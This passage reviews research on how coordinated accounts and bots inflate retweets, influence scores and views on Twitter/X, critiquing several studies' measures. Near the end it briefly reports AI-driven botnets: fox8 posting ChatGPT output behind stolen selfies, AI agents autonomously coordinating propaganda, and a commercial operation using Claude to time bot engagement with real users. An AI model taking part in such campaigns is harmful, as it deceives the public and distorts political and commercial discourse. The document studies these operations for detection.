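Cinelli and colleagues also compared each cascade's share of coordinated accounts with a null model that shuffled the labels at random among the accounts. High shares were more common than in the shuffled data and occurred mostly in small cascades. They inferred that coordinated accounts can get a post started, but that ordinary users drive its later spread.

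That may be true, but the way the team built the dataset would produce much of the same pattern. Every cascade had to include at least one coordinated retweeter, so coordinated accounts make up 100% of the retweeters of a post with a single retweet, but can make up as little as 0.1% for a post with 1,000. The test for coordination also favoured accounts that had retweeted the same unpopular posts, which have small cascades.

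### Who depended on the coordinated accounts

To measure dependence, Cinelli and colleagues invented two *infectivity ratios*. Start with the coordinated account nearest the author, and count all the accounts below it in the tree. Cut that branch off and move on to the nearest coordinated account that remains, until none is left. The first ratio divides the total count by the number of accounts in the cascade apart from the author. The second does the same for outsiders only, meaning accounts that are not coordinated:

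$$\text{outsider ratio} = \frac{\text{outsiders below a coordinated account}}{\text{all outsiders except the author}}$$

The team gives four cascades as examples:

| Accounts in the cascade | Coordinated accounts | Ratio for all accounts | Ratio for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 911 | 108 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the cascade of 20 accounts, 19 are retweeters. The first ratio of 0.37 means that seven of them sat below a coordinated account. The outsider ratio is 0, so all seven were coordinated, and the three outsiders who retweeted the post got it some other way. A researcher who counted only retweets would see 19, 16 of them from coordinated accounts, and might conclude that the operation had gone well, but the tree shows no outsider getting the post through a coordinated account.

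The cascade of five accounts has an outsider ratio of 1, the maximum, but it included only one outsider, so a high ratio can mean little. The ratio is more meaningful for the cascade of 911 accounts, where about 660 of 802 outsiders sit below coordinated accounts. But "below" means only that the latest account they followed to have shared the post was a coordinated one. Many of them may also have followed the author or another retweeter, and would have seen the post anyway.

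The ratios varied widely across the cascades. Cinelli and colleagues concluded that coordinated accounts rarely held effective positions, whatever the size of the cascade.

They drew a second conclusion from the links between coordinated accounts and outsiders. As the share of coordinated accounts in a cascade rose, so did the share of these mixed links, but it levelled off at around half. The team took this to mean that adding coordinated accounts beyond that point brings in no more outsiders. But a mixed link can run in either direction, and the author of every post in the study is an outsider, so a coordinated account that retweets the author creates a mixed link without reaching anyone. In the cascade of 20 accounts, nine coordinated accounts sat below no other coordinated account. If they were all attached to the tree, each got the post from an outsider, so nine of the 19 links, or 47%,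 were mixed. The share could therefore level off at around half even in cascades where no outsider got the post from a coordinated account.

### Against the best possible placement

A low ratio might mean that the coordinated accounts were badly placed, or that nobody could have done better in that cascade. To tell these apart, a researcher can compare what the accounts achieved with the most they could have achieved. Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues (2024) first tried this on Twitter cascades in *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades* and found coordinated accounts "quite inefficient". Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*.

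In the newer study, the influence of the coordinated accounts in a cascade is the number of outsiders directly below them. Accounts further down don't count. The measure is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{outsiders directly below the actual coordinated accounts}}{\text{the most that any placement of as many accounts could achieve}}$$

Suppose ten accounts retweet an author directly, and one of them, a coordinated account, passes the post on to three outsiders. The coordinated account's actual influence is 3. A single coordinated account would have the most influence in the author's place, with ten outsiders directly below it. The ratio of actual to maximum influence is therefore 3/10, or 0.3.

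Trying every placement of the coordinated accounts would take far too long in a big cascade. Di Marco and colleagues' program starts at the ends of the branches and works towards the author. At each account, it records the most outsiders that one, two, three or more coordinated accounts could reach from that point down. It combines these records at the next account up, and always finds the true maximum.

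They applied it to the British cascades that Cinelli and colleagues had rebuilt, keeping those with at least 15 accounts, at least one of them coordinated, and no connected part of more than 4,000 accounts. That left 4,116 cascades. High ratios occurred mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts. In larger ones the ratio settled at around 0.1, so the coordinated accounts reached about 10% of the outsiders that the best placement would have reached.

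The comparison behind the ten per cent figure is harsh, because the best placement can include the author's position, which usually has the most direct retweeters. Cinelli and colleagues had chosen posts whose authors were not coordinated, so the real coordinated accounts could never hold that position. In the example above, if no retweeter had more than three outsiders below it, even the best-placed amplifier would score only 0.3.

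### Simulating the spread

Di Marco and colleagues had no rebuilt cascades for state-backed campaigns. They used accounts that Twitter had identified as part of such campaigns and removed, and ordinary users who had posted about the same subjects. For each campaign, they built a network with a link from each author to each account that had retweeted it, dropped the links that were not statistically significant, and simulated how a message might travel through the network.

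All the coordinated accounts start "active". Each active account gets one chance to activate each account that had retweeted it, and succeeds with probability 0.3. An account with ten retweeters therefore activates about three of them directly. The newly activated accounts then get their chance, and the process repeats until a round activates nobody new. The team ran the simulation 20 times for each network of at least 500 accounts.

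They repeated it with two other sets of starting accounts of the same size. One set was random. They chose the other by k-shell decomposition, which strips away the accounts with the fewest links, then those with the fewest remaining links, and so on, and keeps the accounts that last longest. Other researchers have found such accounts to be good spreaders. The result for each campaign is

$$R = \frac{\text{accounts active at the end, starting from the coordinated accounts}}{\text{accounts active at the end, starting from the k-shell accounts}}$$

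The random accounts generally did worst. Coordinated accounts did better than the k-shell accounts in most of the Iranian campaigns and did well in the campaigns from Ecuador and Cuba, while campaigns linked to Russia, China and Thailand generally had lower values. The ranking of the three sets stayed much the same when the team varied the probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

The final total includes the accounts that were active at the start, because the definition counts every active account. In some networks, these accounts make up a large part of the total. In the network for the United Arab Emirates, 2,148 of the 5,875 accounts were coordinated, so 37% of the network was active before any message had spread. In one of the Russian networks, the share was 24%.

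All three sets have the same number of starters, so counting the starters as reached doesn't change which set reaches the most accounts, but it does push the ratio *R* towards 1. Suppose each set has 370 starters, and the message reaches 130 other accounts when it starts from the coordinated set and 100 when it starts from the k-shell set. Then *R* is 500/470, or 1.06, although the coordinated set spread the message to 30% more accounts. Counting the starters also makes the share of the network "reached" much larger than the share that received the message.

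The simulation measures an account's position in the network, not its persuasiveness. The probability that a message passes along a link is always 0.3, whether the message is a joke or a forged document and whether the person is a loyal supporter or an opponent. The links are old retweets, so an account does well if many accounts retweeted it in the past, even if the operators ran or paid for some of those accounts without Twitter noticing. Because the data are star-shaped, the links run from the original author to each retweeter, and accounts that only passed posts on get no credit. Di Marco and colleagues describe their results as estimates of "structural diffusion potential", not as a record of how posts actually spread.

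They also checked whether the simulation and the ratio ρ agree. In each campaign's network, they built a tree by following the links outwards from the account that could reach the most others. Apart from some very small trees, most had ratios close to 1, and the campaigns with the highest ratios also did best in the simulation. The team took this as evidence that the results don't depend on the method, but both methods used the same links, which weakens that evidence. Each tree also combines retweets of many different posts, and the account at its centre can be coordinated, whereas the original posters in the British cascades never were.

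### Why the results differ

Rizoiu and colleagues found influential bots, Cinelli and colleagues found quick but poorly placed amplifiers, and Di Marco and colleagues found both weak and strong campaigns. Some of the difference between these findings may be real. Di Marco and colleagues suggest that the British accounts may not have been very effective, or that the test for coordination may have picked out the wrong accounts. The second explanation is quite plausible, because enthusiastic supporters of the same party will retweet many of the same posts. It is more certain that the accounts in the state-backed networks were coordinated, because Twitter had tied them to an operation, but Twitter may also have been more likely to notice campaigns that were spreading well.

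The results also depend on which cascades a study includes. *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse* (2020) kept only cascades with a link to a web page and at least 100 different retweeters. Its data include 233 state-sponsored trolls (accounts that people run by hand for a government), and 12 of them, or 5%, had written one of the original posts, compared with 0.2% of the 3.6 million regular users. The 233 exclude any troll who neither wrote nor retweeted a post that met these criteria. The British data could include a post with only one retweet, but not a post written by a coordinated account.

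The definitions of influence differ so much that the same retweet can score anything from zero to the maximum. Suppose that, in the worked example with three posts, only the second account, which has 100 followers, is coordinated. The star-shaped data record only that two accounts retweeted the author.

| Measure | Score of the second account |
|---|---|
| Retweets received | 0 |
| Rizoiu and colleagues, with squares | 0.0625 |
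| The same without squares | 0.25 |
| Outsider ratio, if the third account follows the second | 1 (the maximum) |
| Outsider ratio, if it follows only the author | 0 |
| Share of the best placement, if the third account follows the second | 1 (the maximum) |
| Share of the best placement, if it follows only the author | 0 |
| Simulation on the star-shaped data | 1 account active out of 3, the starter itself |

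A follow link between two accounts moves two of the measures from one end of their range to the other and doesn't affect the rest. Only the two probability scores reflect any uncertainty about where the third account found the post, and they differ by a factor of four.

Di Marco and colleagues used the same ratio for the state-backed campaigns and the British election, but on cascades rebuilt so differently that the gap between 10% and nearly 100% can't be put down to the campaigns alone. To separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the methods, a researcher would have to rebuild the state-backed cascades in the same way as the British ones, with the same rule about who may be the author.

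## Retweets bought, repeated or made by other bots

The reconstructions in the previous section all start from a list of retweets, and anyone can buy retweets. Golbeck (2019) bought some as an experiment in *Benford's Law can detect malicious social bots*. According to *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, which reuses the data, Golbeck opened a Twitter account with no followers, wrote 18 deliberately dull posts so that real users would ignore them, and paid vendors for 100 retweets of each. If the vendors delivered in full, the account received 1,800 retweets, with a mean and a median of 100 per post. Although nobody had any reason to read it, the account would score higher than the invented accounts A, B and C on all three measures.

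### The accounts that sell retweets

*Characterizing Retweet Bots* examined the accounts that had retweeted the dull posts. About three and a half years after the purchase, 862 were still open. Most of these seem to have been ordinary people's accounts that were later hacked. Thirty-three owners had posted that their account was hacked, and one had tried to delete all the unwanted retweets but still had more than 2,000 posts. Nearly all the accounts were active between March and August 2017. On 25 August, 379 of them posted, but only 17 did the next day.

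The team also used these accounts to find others. If a hired account had retweeted another post, that post's other retweeters were probably for hire too. The team kept the 5,332 of these that Twitter had since suspended. Of those, 3,750 were created within four days in October 2013, and most didn't begin retweeting in earnest until 2015.

Few of the hired accounts seemed to post unusually often. The average open account posted about 40 times on its busiest day, compared with about 60 for the human accounts in the comparison group. A hacked account keeps its owner's followers, so bought retweets may have shown some of the dull posts to a few real people, but the count of 100 retweets would be the same whether or not they did.

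Vendors still sell fake shares. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms, including X and Bluesky, between September and November 2025 and bought reactions to them. The posts received 16,025 shares, and the researchers identified 30,011 fake accounts behind the comments, likes and shares.

Five weeks after the purchase, X had removed 82% of the fake accounts that had delivered the engagement. After four weeks, 43% of the fake engagement on X was still up, compared with 74% in the same test in 2020. If retweets vanish at the same rate as other reactions, a bought count of 100 would fall to about 43 in a month, so a ranking would depend on when the researcher collected the data. The Russian network VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place, so a researcher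 there could find a high count and no accounts left to examine.

### A thousand accounts and three influence scores

In the early 2010s several companies sold rankings of social media users by influence. Klout gave each user a score up to 100, based mainly on how often others had retweeted and mentioned them in the previous 90 days, and by October 2014 it covered more than 620 million users. Kred used a scale up to 1,000 and counted retweets, replies, mentions and new followers over 1,000 days. Retweet Rank ordered Twitter users by recent retweets and by followers. Businesses paid to reach users with high scores. In 2011 Chevrolet offered three-day test drives to selected people with a Klout score of at least 35, and some recruiters used the scores to choose candidates.

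Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The Rise of Social Botnets*, tested whether bots could raise these scores with no outside help. They bought 1,000 Twitter accounts that had never interacted with anyone and had some follow, mention or retweet others in the group. Retweets raised all three scores. Followers raised Kred and Retweet Rank but not Klout. At the highest rate of retweeting, the target accounts passed the 90th percentile of scored users on all three services within two days. Twitter suspended none of the accounts in these tests.

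In one test, each target received 100 retweets a day for a week from one bot, ten bots or a hundred. Kred and Retweet Rank gave much the same score in all three cases. Only Klout gave a higher score when more bots did the retweeting. On this evidence, Kred and Retweet Rank would have given similar scores to account A, with its 1,000 different retweeters, and account C, with its loyal 20.

Klout was harder to manipulate but still vulnerable, because running a hundred bots is not much harder than running one. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed counting only reactions from users already known to be credible. But this requires deciding who is credible, which brings back the errors of bot detection.

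### Undoing a retweet and doing it again

Each time a user undoes a retweet and makes it again, the post may reappear in followers' timelines. This increases the count of retweet events but should not increase the number shown on the post. Toya and colleagues call an account a repeater of a post if it retweeted that post at least three times, since a second retweet may be accidental.

They found 895,086 posts with at least one repeater among their 4.43 billion retweets. For each post they calculated how many of the retweets were repeats:

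$$\text{repeat ratio} = \frac{\text{retweets} - \text{distinct retweeters}}{\text{retweets}}$$

Even among these posts, repeats usually made up only about 1% of the retweets (median 0.012). But on 7,723 posts, repeats made up more than nine tenths of the retweets. Typically only one account had reacted to such a post, and that account must have retweeted it at least eleven times.

A small group did most of the repeating. Of the 357,044 accounts that were repeaters of at least one post, 8,685 (2.4%) were repeaters of 100 or more, and this group accounted for 88% of all repeated pairs of account and post.

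#### Whether repeating brings in new people

Toya and colleagues next asked whether posts grew more after early repeats. They paired each post that had received repeats in its first hours with one that had received none but had begun at a similar time, reached a similar size and grown along a similar curve. They compared how many distinct accounts had reacted to each post after seven days.

They also estimated the usual reach of the account that repeated most. They had no view or follower counts, so they took other posts that the account had retweeted just once in the previous 30 days and found the median number of distinct accounts that reacted within six hours of each retweet. They divided the repeaters into three equal groups by this figure. The table converts their results into percentages, where 100% means that the post with repeats ended up the same size as its partner.

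| Usual reach of the main repeater | Repeats in first hour | Repeats in first 3 hours | Repeats in first 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 44% | 41% | 42% |
| Middle | 111% | 73% | 68% |
| High | 130% | 96% | 79% |
| All | 86% | 66% | 61% |

Posts that low-reach accounts kept repeating ended up less than half the size of the posts they were paired with. In a regression that included both reach and the number of repeats in the first hour, doubling reach was associated with about 17% more reacting accounts, and doubling the number of repeats was associated with about 15% fewer.

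Repeating a post is very unlikely to drive people away from it, so the low figures probably reflect which accounts repeat which posts. Accounts with little reach may keep repeating posts that are already failing, and a post's first hours may not show that it is about to stall.

A second comparison deals with part of this. It matched each post that had repeated retweets with a post that an account of similar reach, also a repeater elsewhere, had retweeted exactly once. Posts with repeats in the first three, six, 12 or 24 hours ended up within about 6% of their partners' size, while those with repeats in the first hour were about 20% larger. Posts with repeats still tended to do better than their partners when the repeater had high reach or several accounts were repeating, but several accounts may also retweet a post repeatedly because it is already doing well.

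The first retweet by a well-connected account seems to bring in that account's audience, and further ones seem to add little. This is plausible, but the evidence is narrow. The researchers could find a suitable match for at most 7% of the posts with early repeats, and for only 0.5% in the longest window. They studied only posts that X's software had classed as Japanese, in discussions with at least 1,000 reactions, so a post that someone repeated fifty times without any response would be missing. They describe the study as exploratory and the results as associations, not effects.

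#### What the organised repeaters promote

A post can have many repeaters without being part of an organised operation. The post with the most repeaters, 18,874, was a convenience store chain's giveaway that invited people to enter every day, and none of its repeaters was among the 8,685 habitual repeaters. To find organised repeating, Toya and colleagues looked for posts where habitual repeaters numbered at least three and made up at least half of all repeaters. These were only 9.5% of the posts but received 83% of the repeated retweets.

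Of these organised repeats, 98% went to posts written only in Chinese characters, and 0.4% to posts with political or electoral words. About a fifth matched the researchers' word lists for adult content or offers of quick money. The other four fifths matched no list, partly because the lists were weighted towards Japanese, and the researchers judged them to be commercial spam after reading samples. The conclusion that organised repeating mostly promotes spam therefore rests on samples, though the political share would have to be many times larger than measured to overturn it. The researchers left the Chinese-script spam out of their analysis of growth, so the finding about reach does not cover the posts that received most of the repeats.

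Political posts were repeated too, but in a different pattern. Of the repeated posts, 151,409 contained political or electoral words, and on 81% of these a single account did all the repeating, typically three to nine times. The data can't show whether these accounts were paid or belonged to keen supporters.

### Bots that react to other bots

Several of the same researchers studied a much larger population in a related set of posts (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026, *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*). They looked at posts from May 2024 to March 2026 by accounts that write mostly in Chinese but whose posts X's software had classed as Japanese. They counted a wording as coordinated if more than three accounts posted it and at least one posted it more than three times. An account was coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts. This gave 734,173 accounts and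 about 495 million posts.

Some of these posts would rank near the top by engagement. The accounts wrote 116,532 posts that each drew at least 1,000 reactions, for a total of 486 million, or about 4,170 per post. Just under half of the reactions were retweets. Most of the retweets came from other coordinated accounts, and 99.9% were within two steps of the original post. Only 0.038% of the accounts' posts were political. Much of the rest was money offers, good wishes and strings of words with no discernible meaning.

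Original posts that a language model had labelled as illegal material did reach accounts outside the Chinese-language group, which produced up to 41% of the reactions. Human coders disagreed with most of those labels, and explicit sexual vocabulary predicted outside reactions better than the label did.

Money may explain why bots react to each other. In November 2024 X began paying users according to engagement from paying subscribers instead of advertisements shown among the replies, and coordinated posting jumped five days later. Ichikawa and colleagues consider the link tentative because ordinary Chinese-language accounts also posted far more that day, and a change in how X classifies language could have caused both jumps.

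Researchers can recognise accounts this crude by their repeated wording. Language models remove that clue. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of Telegram, points out that every message in a campaign can be a new paraphrase or translation.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found one such network because its operator had carelessly let accounts tweet ChatGPT's refusals, in which it often begins by calling itself an AI language model. A search for that phrase returned 9,112 accounts, and a check of 100 suggested that about three quarters were people talking about ChatGPT. Some of the rest repeatedly linked to the same three suspicious websites. The researchers defined the network as the 1,140 accounts they found linking to those websites, and named it fox8 after one of the sites.

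The fox8 accounts posted a fairly even mix of original tweets, replies and retweets, mostly about cryptocurrency, and used stolen selfies to look like people. Each had about 74 followers on average, around 14 of them other fox8 accounts. To test whether the accounts engaged with each other unusually often, Yang and Menczer compared them with the other accounts that had used the same phrase, which at least shared an interest in AI. One account had replied to the other in 0.2% of possible fox8 pairs, about twelve times the 0.016% among the comparison accounts. Retweets showed a similar pattern.

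Even a rate of 0.2% can raise an account's rank considerably. A typical fox8 account had received retweets from about three others in the network. In the 2016 debate data, one retweet was enough to outrank roughly seven users in eight, so retweets from three other bots would place an account above most humans without any human retweeting it. The fox8 accounts also interacted with accounts outside the network, but the study doesn't measure how those accounts responded.

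Existing tools for detecting machine-written text could not distinguish these accounts from people. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) uses the same data but instead compares each account with its own past. The bots varied what they did (posting, replying, retweeting) about as much as humans, but they changed the content of their posts more.

Newer systems need less scripting. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes AI agents that, given a goal and a list of teammates, write their own posts, copy what has worked for the others and repeat each other's messages in slightly different words. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) reports a real commercial operation that used Claude to decide when its bots should comment on, like or re-share posts by genuine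 users. A search for accounts that mostly engage with each other could miss this kind of operation, because its bots engaged with people.

### Four checks on a retweet count

An analyst who has the list of retweeters can start by comparing the number of different accounts on it with the number of retweets:

$$U = \frac{\text{distinct retweeters}}{\text{total retweets}}$$

For one post, *U* is 1 minus the repeat ratio above, and it falls well below 1 only when accounts have retweeted the post repeatedly. Across all of an account's posts, it also falls when the same few accounts retweet many of them. A and B both have a *U* of 1, and C has 0.02. Mentions show the same contrast in real data. Among accounts that sent at least 1,000 mentions in Ichikawa and colleagues' study, the median coordinated account addressed nine different accounts in 2,465 mentions, while the median ordinary Chinese-language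 account addressed 428 in 1,550.

A low *U* can also mean a small and devoted readership. A vendor with many accounts can produce a high *U* by using a different account for each retweet, so a high *U* doesn't prove that the posts have an audience. At least 862 different accounts retweeted Golbeck's dull posts, which gave the posts a *U* of at least 0.48, even though the buyer had paid for every retweet.

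The next check is whether the same accounts turn up on different posts. For two posts with sets of retweeters *R*₁ and *R*₂, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1 \cup R_2|}$$

The overlap runs from 0, when two posts share no retweeters, to 1, when they share all of them. It is 0 for any two of A's posts and 1 for any two of C's. The overlap has to be larger than chance would produce. If two posts are each retweeted by 100 accounts picked at random from a subject's 10,000 followers, they will share about one retweeter.

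Duo Security's *Anatomy of Twitter Bots* describes a search for amplifier bots that started from one known amplifier. A script picked out the posts this account had retweeted that had more than 50 retweets and over five times as many retweets as likes, then collected the other accounts that had retweeted them. Twitter returned only 100 retweeters per request, so the script could miss many of the accounts that retweeted a popular post. A high ratio of retweets to likes is also a weaker sign of artificial retweeting now that the vendors who sell retweets also sell likes.

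Checking for overlap in what accounts retweet can wrongly flag unconnected people and miss accounts that are run together. Fans of a football club retweet the same posts without any operator, and Di Marco and colleagues point out that viral trends and memes also lead strangers to act alike. The 30,011 accounts in the 2025 purchase test left about 71,000 comments, likes and shares, an average of 2.4 each, so many of them probably appeared on only one or two posts.

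The most striking sign of bought retweets in the black-market data is how quickly retweets follow one another. Successive retweets came 3.4 seconds apart on average on posts that the hired accounts had promoted, compared with 1,469 seconds (about 24 minutes) on posts with similar numbers of retweets that human accounts had retweeted. The delay between a post and its retweets is a less useful sign. Humans were more likely than the hired accounts to retweet within a minute of a post appearing. The hired accounts typically waited between eight and 80 minutes, perhaps because some customers bought retweets only after a post had done poorly.

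Bursts are also becoming rarer, at least in the Japanese data. In April 2025, accounts acting within a minute of each other dominated 19% of the newly promoted posts with organised repeats. From October the share was between 3% and 5%, while the typical gap between repeats by the same account moved towards 24 hours. A test with a 60-second window would miss most of these posts. It would also flag some posts without organised repeats, since breaking news from a large account can easily attract fifty retweets in three minutes.

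Account age can identify the crudest operations. The median coordinated account in Ichikawa and colleagues' data made its first and last posts less than two days apart, and accounts in the group were opened about nine seconds apart. X later suspended 97% of them, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. But a new account may belong to a genuine newcomer, and a check on age alone would have missed most of the fox8 accounts, which were typically more than seven years old.

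Creation dates reveal more when accounts are examined as a group. Of the suspended black-market accounts, 70% were created in the same four days in 2013, a pattern that would show however long the delay before their first retweet. The hacked accounts had no such cluster because real people had opened them over several years, so they would have seemed ordinary to an analyst looking only at dates.

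## View counts and how they relate to retweets

Even a list of retweeters that passes every check shows only who retweeted a post, not how many other people saw it. For that, a researcher needs the view count, which Twitter used to show only to a post's author. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) reports that Twitter made the count public on 15 December 2022 and announced on 5 January 2023 that researchers could download it. The studies of bots in the 2016 debate, the Catalan referendum and the 2019 British election therefore had no view counts.

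### What a view count leaves out

A view count is the number of times a post was displayed. Three people who each scroll past a post twice produce six views, as do six people who each read it carefully once. The count does not measure how many people saw the post or whether they paid attention.

The view count doesn't separate people from software. A bot that retweets through Twitter's API may never load the post on a screen, but a bot that uses the app or website like a person does load it and could add views. An operator with enough bots of the second kind could inflate both the view count and the retweet count.

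Pfeffer and colleagues collected 22,144 tweets, excluding retweets, within seconds of posting on 6 January 2023 and checked each one's views 99 times over about half an hour. By the end, the mean was 46.2 views and the median was seven. About 0.5% of the tweets had more than 1,000 views, and 15.6% had none. It is odd that any had none, because Twitter counted authors' views of their own tweets. Pfeffer and colleagues wondered whether Twitter was hiding some tweets without deleting them. Software may instead have posted some of the tweets with no views without anyone opening the app.

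They also followed about 5,000 tweets for eleven hours and checked them again after a day. A typical tweet got half of its first-day views within 80 minutes, but this *half-life* varied a lot and had a mean of 132 minutes. In the half-hour sample, views came fastest an average of 72 seconds after posting.

The team concluded that about 95% of tweets gain no relevant number of views after the first day. That is a little strong, because 28.6% of the tweets gained between 10% and 50% more views between the first and third days, and another 5.5% gained more than 50%. The measurements date from January 2023, and a change in how X ranks posts could lengthen or shorten the half-life.

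Comparisons of view counts depend heavily on when the counts were collected. The median tweet had 3.75 times as many views after a day as after about 20 minutes. If a researcher records one post after 20 minutes and another after a day, the older one may seem nearly four times as popular even if the two would have equal views at the same age.

### Two posts with five retweets each

Suppose Gina and Hugo each write a post that gets five retweets. Gina's five retweeters have 50 followers each. Four of Hugo's retweeters also have 50 followers each, but the fifth has two million. If 2% of each retweeter's followers see the post once, Gina's post gets five views from its retweets and Hugo's gets about 40,000.

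Recommendations can change this completely. If X shows Gina's post to strangers 10,000 times, her post has 10,005 views.

| | Gina's post | Hugo's post |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets | 5 | 5 |
| Retweeters' followers, added up | 250 | 2,000,200 |
| Views from those followers | 5 | 40,004 |
| Views per retweet | 1 | 8,001 |
| Views per retweet if X also shows Gina's post to strangers | 2,001 | 8,001 |

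Hugo's fifth retweeter has a plausible number of followers, since Seth MacFarlane had more than five times as many during the 2016 debate. The 10,000 strangers are plausible too, given how much of the "For You" feed comes from accounts that users don't follow. According to *The Significance of User Characteristics for Reposting Prediction on X* (2025), a like doesn't put a post on the timelines of the liker's followers, so a retweet is a better clue to extra views than a like, though still a poor one.

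X's algorithm also favours some authors over others. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) describes a seven-week experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active X users to the ranked feed or a chronological one. The ranked feed favoured conservative content and political activists over traditional news outlets. Five retweets may therefore bring an activist more views than they bring a newspaper, even if the retweeters have the same number of followers.

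### How many views go with one retweet

Measured ratios of views to retweets are hard to find, even for 2025 and 2026. Pfeffer and colleagues collected both retweet and view counts but left the relation between them for another paper. They noticed that some tweets' views levelled off quickly while others' kept growing, and that the tweets in the second group had 29% more views after a day. They assumed, but didn't check, that the tweets whose views levelled off had received few or no retweets.

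Two of the datasets can be combined to estimate the average number of views per retweet. *Just Another Day on Twitter* covers one full day in September 2022, when users made about 1.03 retweets for every post that was not a retweet. If that ratio held in January 2023, and if displays of a retweet count towards the original, the mean of 46.2 views after half an hour works out at about 45 views per retweet. Multiplying by 3.75 to cover the whole first day gives roughly 170.

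This estimate is only accurate to within an order of magnitude. The growth factor of 3.75 is a median, but a few very popular tweets account for much of the mean, and they may grow quite differently. Musk's round figure of 100 reads per like is similar.

An average of 170 views per retweet would suggest about 850 views for a post with five retweets. The average is unreliable for a single post, such as Gina's or Hugo's, because the actual figure could be far below or above it. If a post is still online, looking up its view count is quicker and more accurate.

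### Adding up followers

Before 2023, researchers who wanted an audience figure often added up the followers of everyone who had posted or retweeted a message. Marketing firms call the result potential reach. Some researchers still calculate it for older data, such as Alvarez-Zuzek, Bascur and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets*. They had 407.9 million tweets from January 2020 to March 2023, collected at or just after posting, when likes and retweets had not yet accumulated. They defined the exposure of a set of tweets *S* as

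$$E(S) = \sum_{m \in S} K_{u(m)}$$

where *K* is the number of followers that the author of message *m* had when posting it.

By this measure, tweets linking to reliable sources made up 13.4% of the tweets and 18.3% of the exposure. Tweets linking to unreliable sources made up 5.7% of the tweets and 5.6% of the exposure, and tweets about scientific publications made up 1.54% of the tweets and 0.28% of the exposure. Science tweets had a smaller share of the exposure than of the tweets because users who shared science had an average of 6,245 followers, compared with 34,239 for users who shared unreliable sources.

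The formula almost always overstates how many people saw something, because it counts every follower as having seen every post. It also counts the same follower again for each post, so an account with 1,000 followers that posts ten times gets an exposure of 10,000. If two accounts have exactly the same followers, it counts each follower twice. At best, the result is the largest number of views that followers could have produced by seeing each post once, not a number of people.

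In the example, Hugo's retweeters have a potential reach of two million, fifty times the views they brought. But potential reach underestimates the views of Gina's post once X recommends it, because 250 followers can't account for 10,005 views. So potential reach isn't even a reliable upper limit on views when a platform shows posts to strangers.

Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues mostly compare each group's share of views, which is safer than quoting total views. If about 2% of followers see any given post, regardless of who wrote it, the 2% cancels out and the shares are correct. The shares would be wrong if the feed favours one group's posts, or if a larger proportion of one group's followers are bots or abandoned accounts.

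A bot operator can also inflate potential reach by buying followers or having the bots follow each other, because every fake follower counts as much as a real one.

### Estimating views from past retweets

Pisani and colleagues tried to separate what people see from how they react, in a model that they fitted to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They divided accounts into "leaders" (politicians, parties and news outlets) and the users who retweeted them. The model predicts how often each user will retweet each leader next month. The first step is to estimate how many of the leaders' posts the user will see:

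$$\text{views} = a \times (\text{user's retweets last month}) + b$$

Everyone sees *b* posts, plus *a* more for each retweet they made the month before. The model then divides these views among the leaders. A leader gets a larger share of the views if it posts a lot, or if the user and people with similar tastes retweeted it before. The expected number of retweets is

$$\text{retweets of a leader} = \text{views} \times q \times p$$

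where *q* is the leader's share of the user's views, and *p* is the probability that the user retweets a post by that leader after seeing it. To get *p*, the model takes the share of the leader's posts that the user retweeted last month and raises it to a power δ.

For example, suppose a user retweeted 10 of a newspaper's 100 posts last month and nothing else. With the invented values *a* = 5, *b* = 20, *q* = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the user sees 5 × 10 + 20 = 70 posts in the model, half of them from the newspaper, and retweets each of those 35 with probability √0.1, or about 0.32. The expected number of retweets is about 11.

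Pisani and colleagues had no view counts, so they could not measure *a*, which they call the "effective view-to-retweet ratio". They chose *a* and the other settings to make the predicted retweets match the real ones. Many combinations of views and willingness to retweet produce the same number of retweets. With δ at 1, the user in the example would retweet with probability 0.1 and would have to see about 221 posts, instead of 70, to make the same 11 retweets.

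The model predicted the next month's retweets better than repeating the last month's in 54 of 55 months. The exception was March 2020, when Italy's first COVID-19 lockdown began. This is decent evidence that the model can predict retweets, but it doesn't test the estimated views. The team also kept only users who had retweeted at least one of the leaders in every month of a year, between 7,393 and 9,432 people at a time. The data therefore exclude people who read without retweeting, who are probably most of any post's audience.

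The simulations are more useful here than the ratio. In them, Pisani and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, without changing how many posts each user saw or how willing they were to retweet each leader. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month, although they rose in about a third of the months. A different change to the ranking raised them by 3.8. If real feeds work similarly, a bot's retweets can rise or fall because X changed its ranking, even if users like the bot's posts as much as before.

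### Twitter's own figures for 2016

Twitter always had the view counts, and it gave some of them to the US Congress after the 2016 election. Its acting general counsel reported them in written answers to senators' follow-up questions after a Senate hearing in October 2017 (Edgett (2018), in *Sean Edgett's Answers to Questions for the Record*). Twitter found 50,258 automated accounts linked to Russia that tweeted about the election between 1 September and 15 November 2016. These accounts posted about 2.12 million automated tweets about the election, which received about 454.7 million views within seven days of posting.

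Edgett also reported that the 454.7 million views were only 0.49% of the views of all election tweets over the same seven-day windows, which implies a total of about 93 billion. Even if all these views had come from American adults, the average would have been fewer than two views per adult in eleven weeks.

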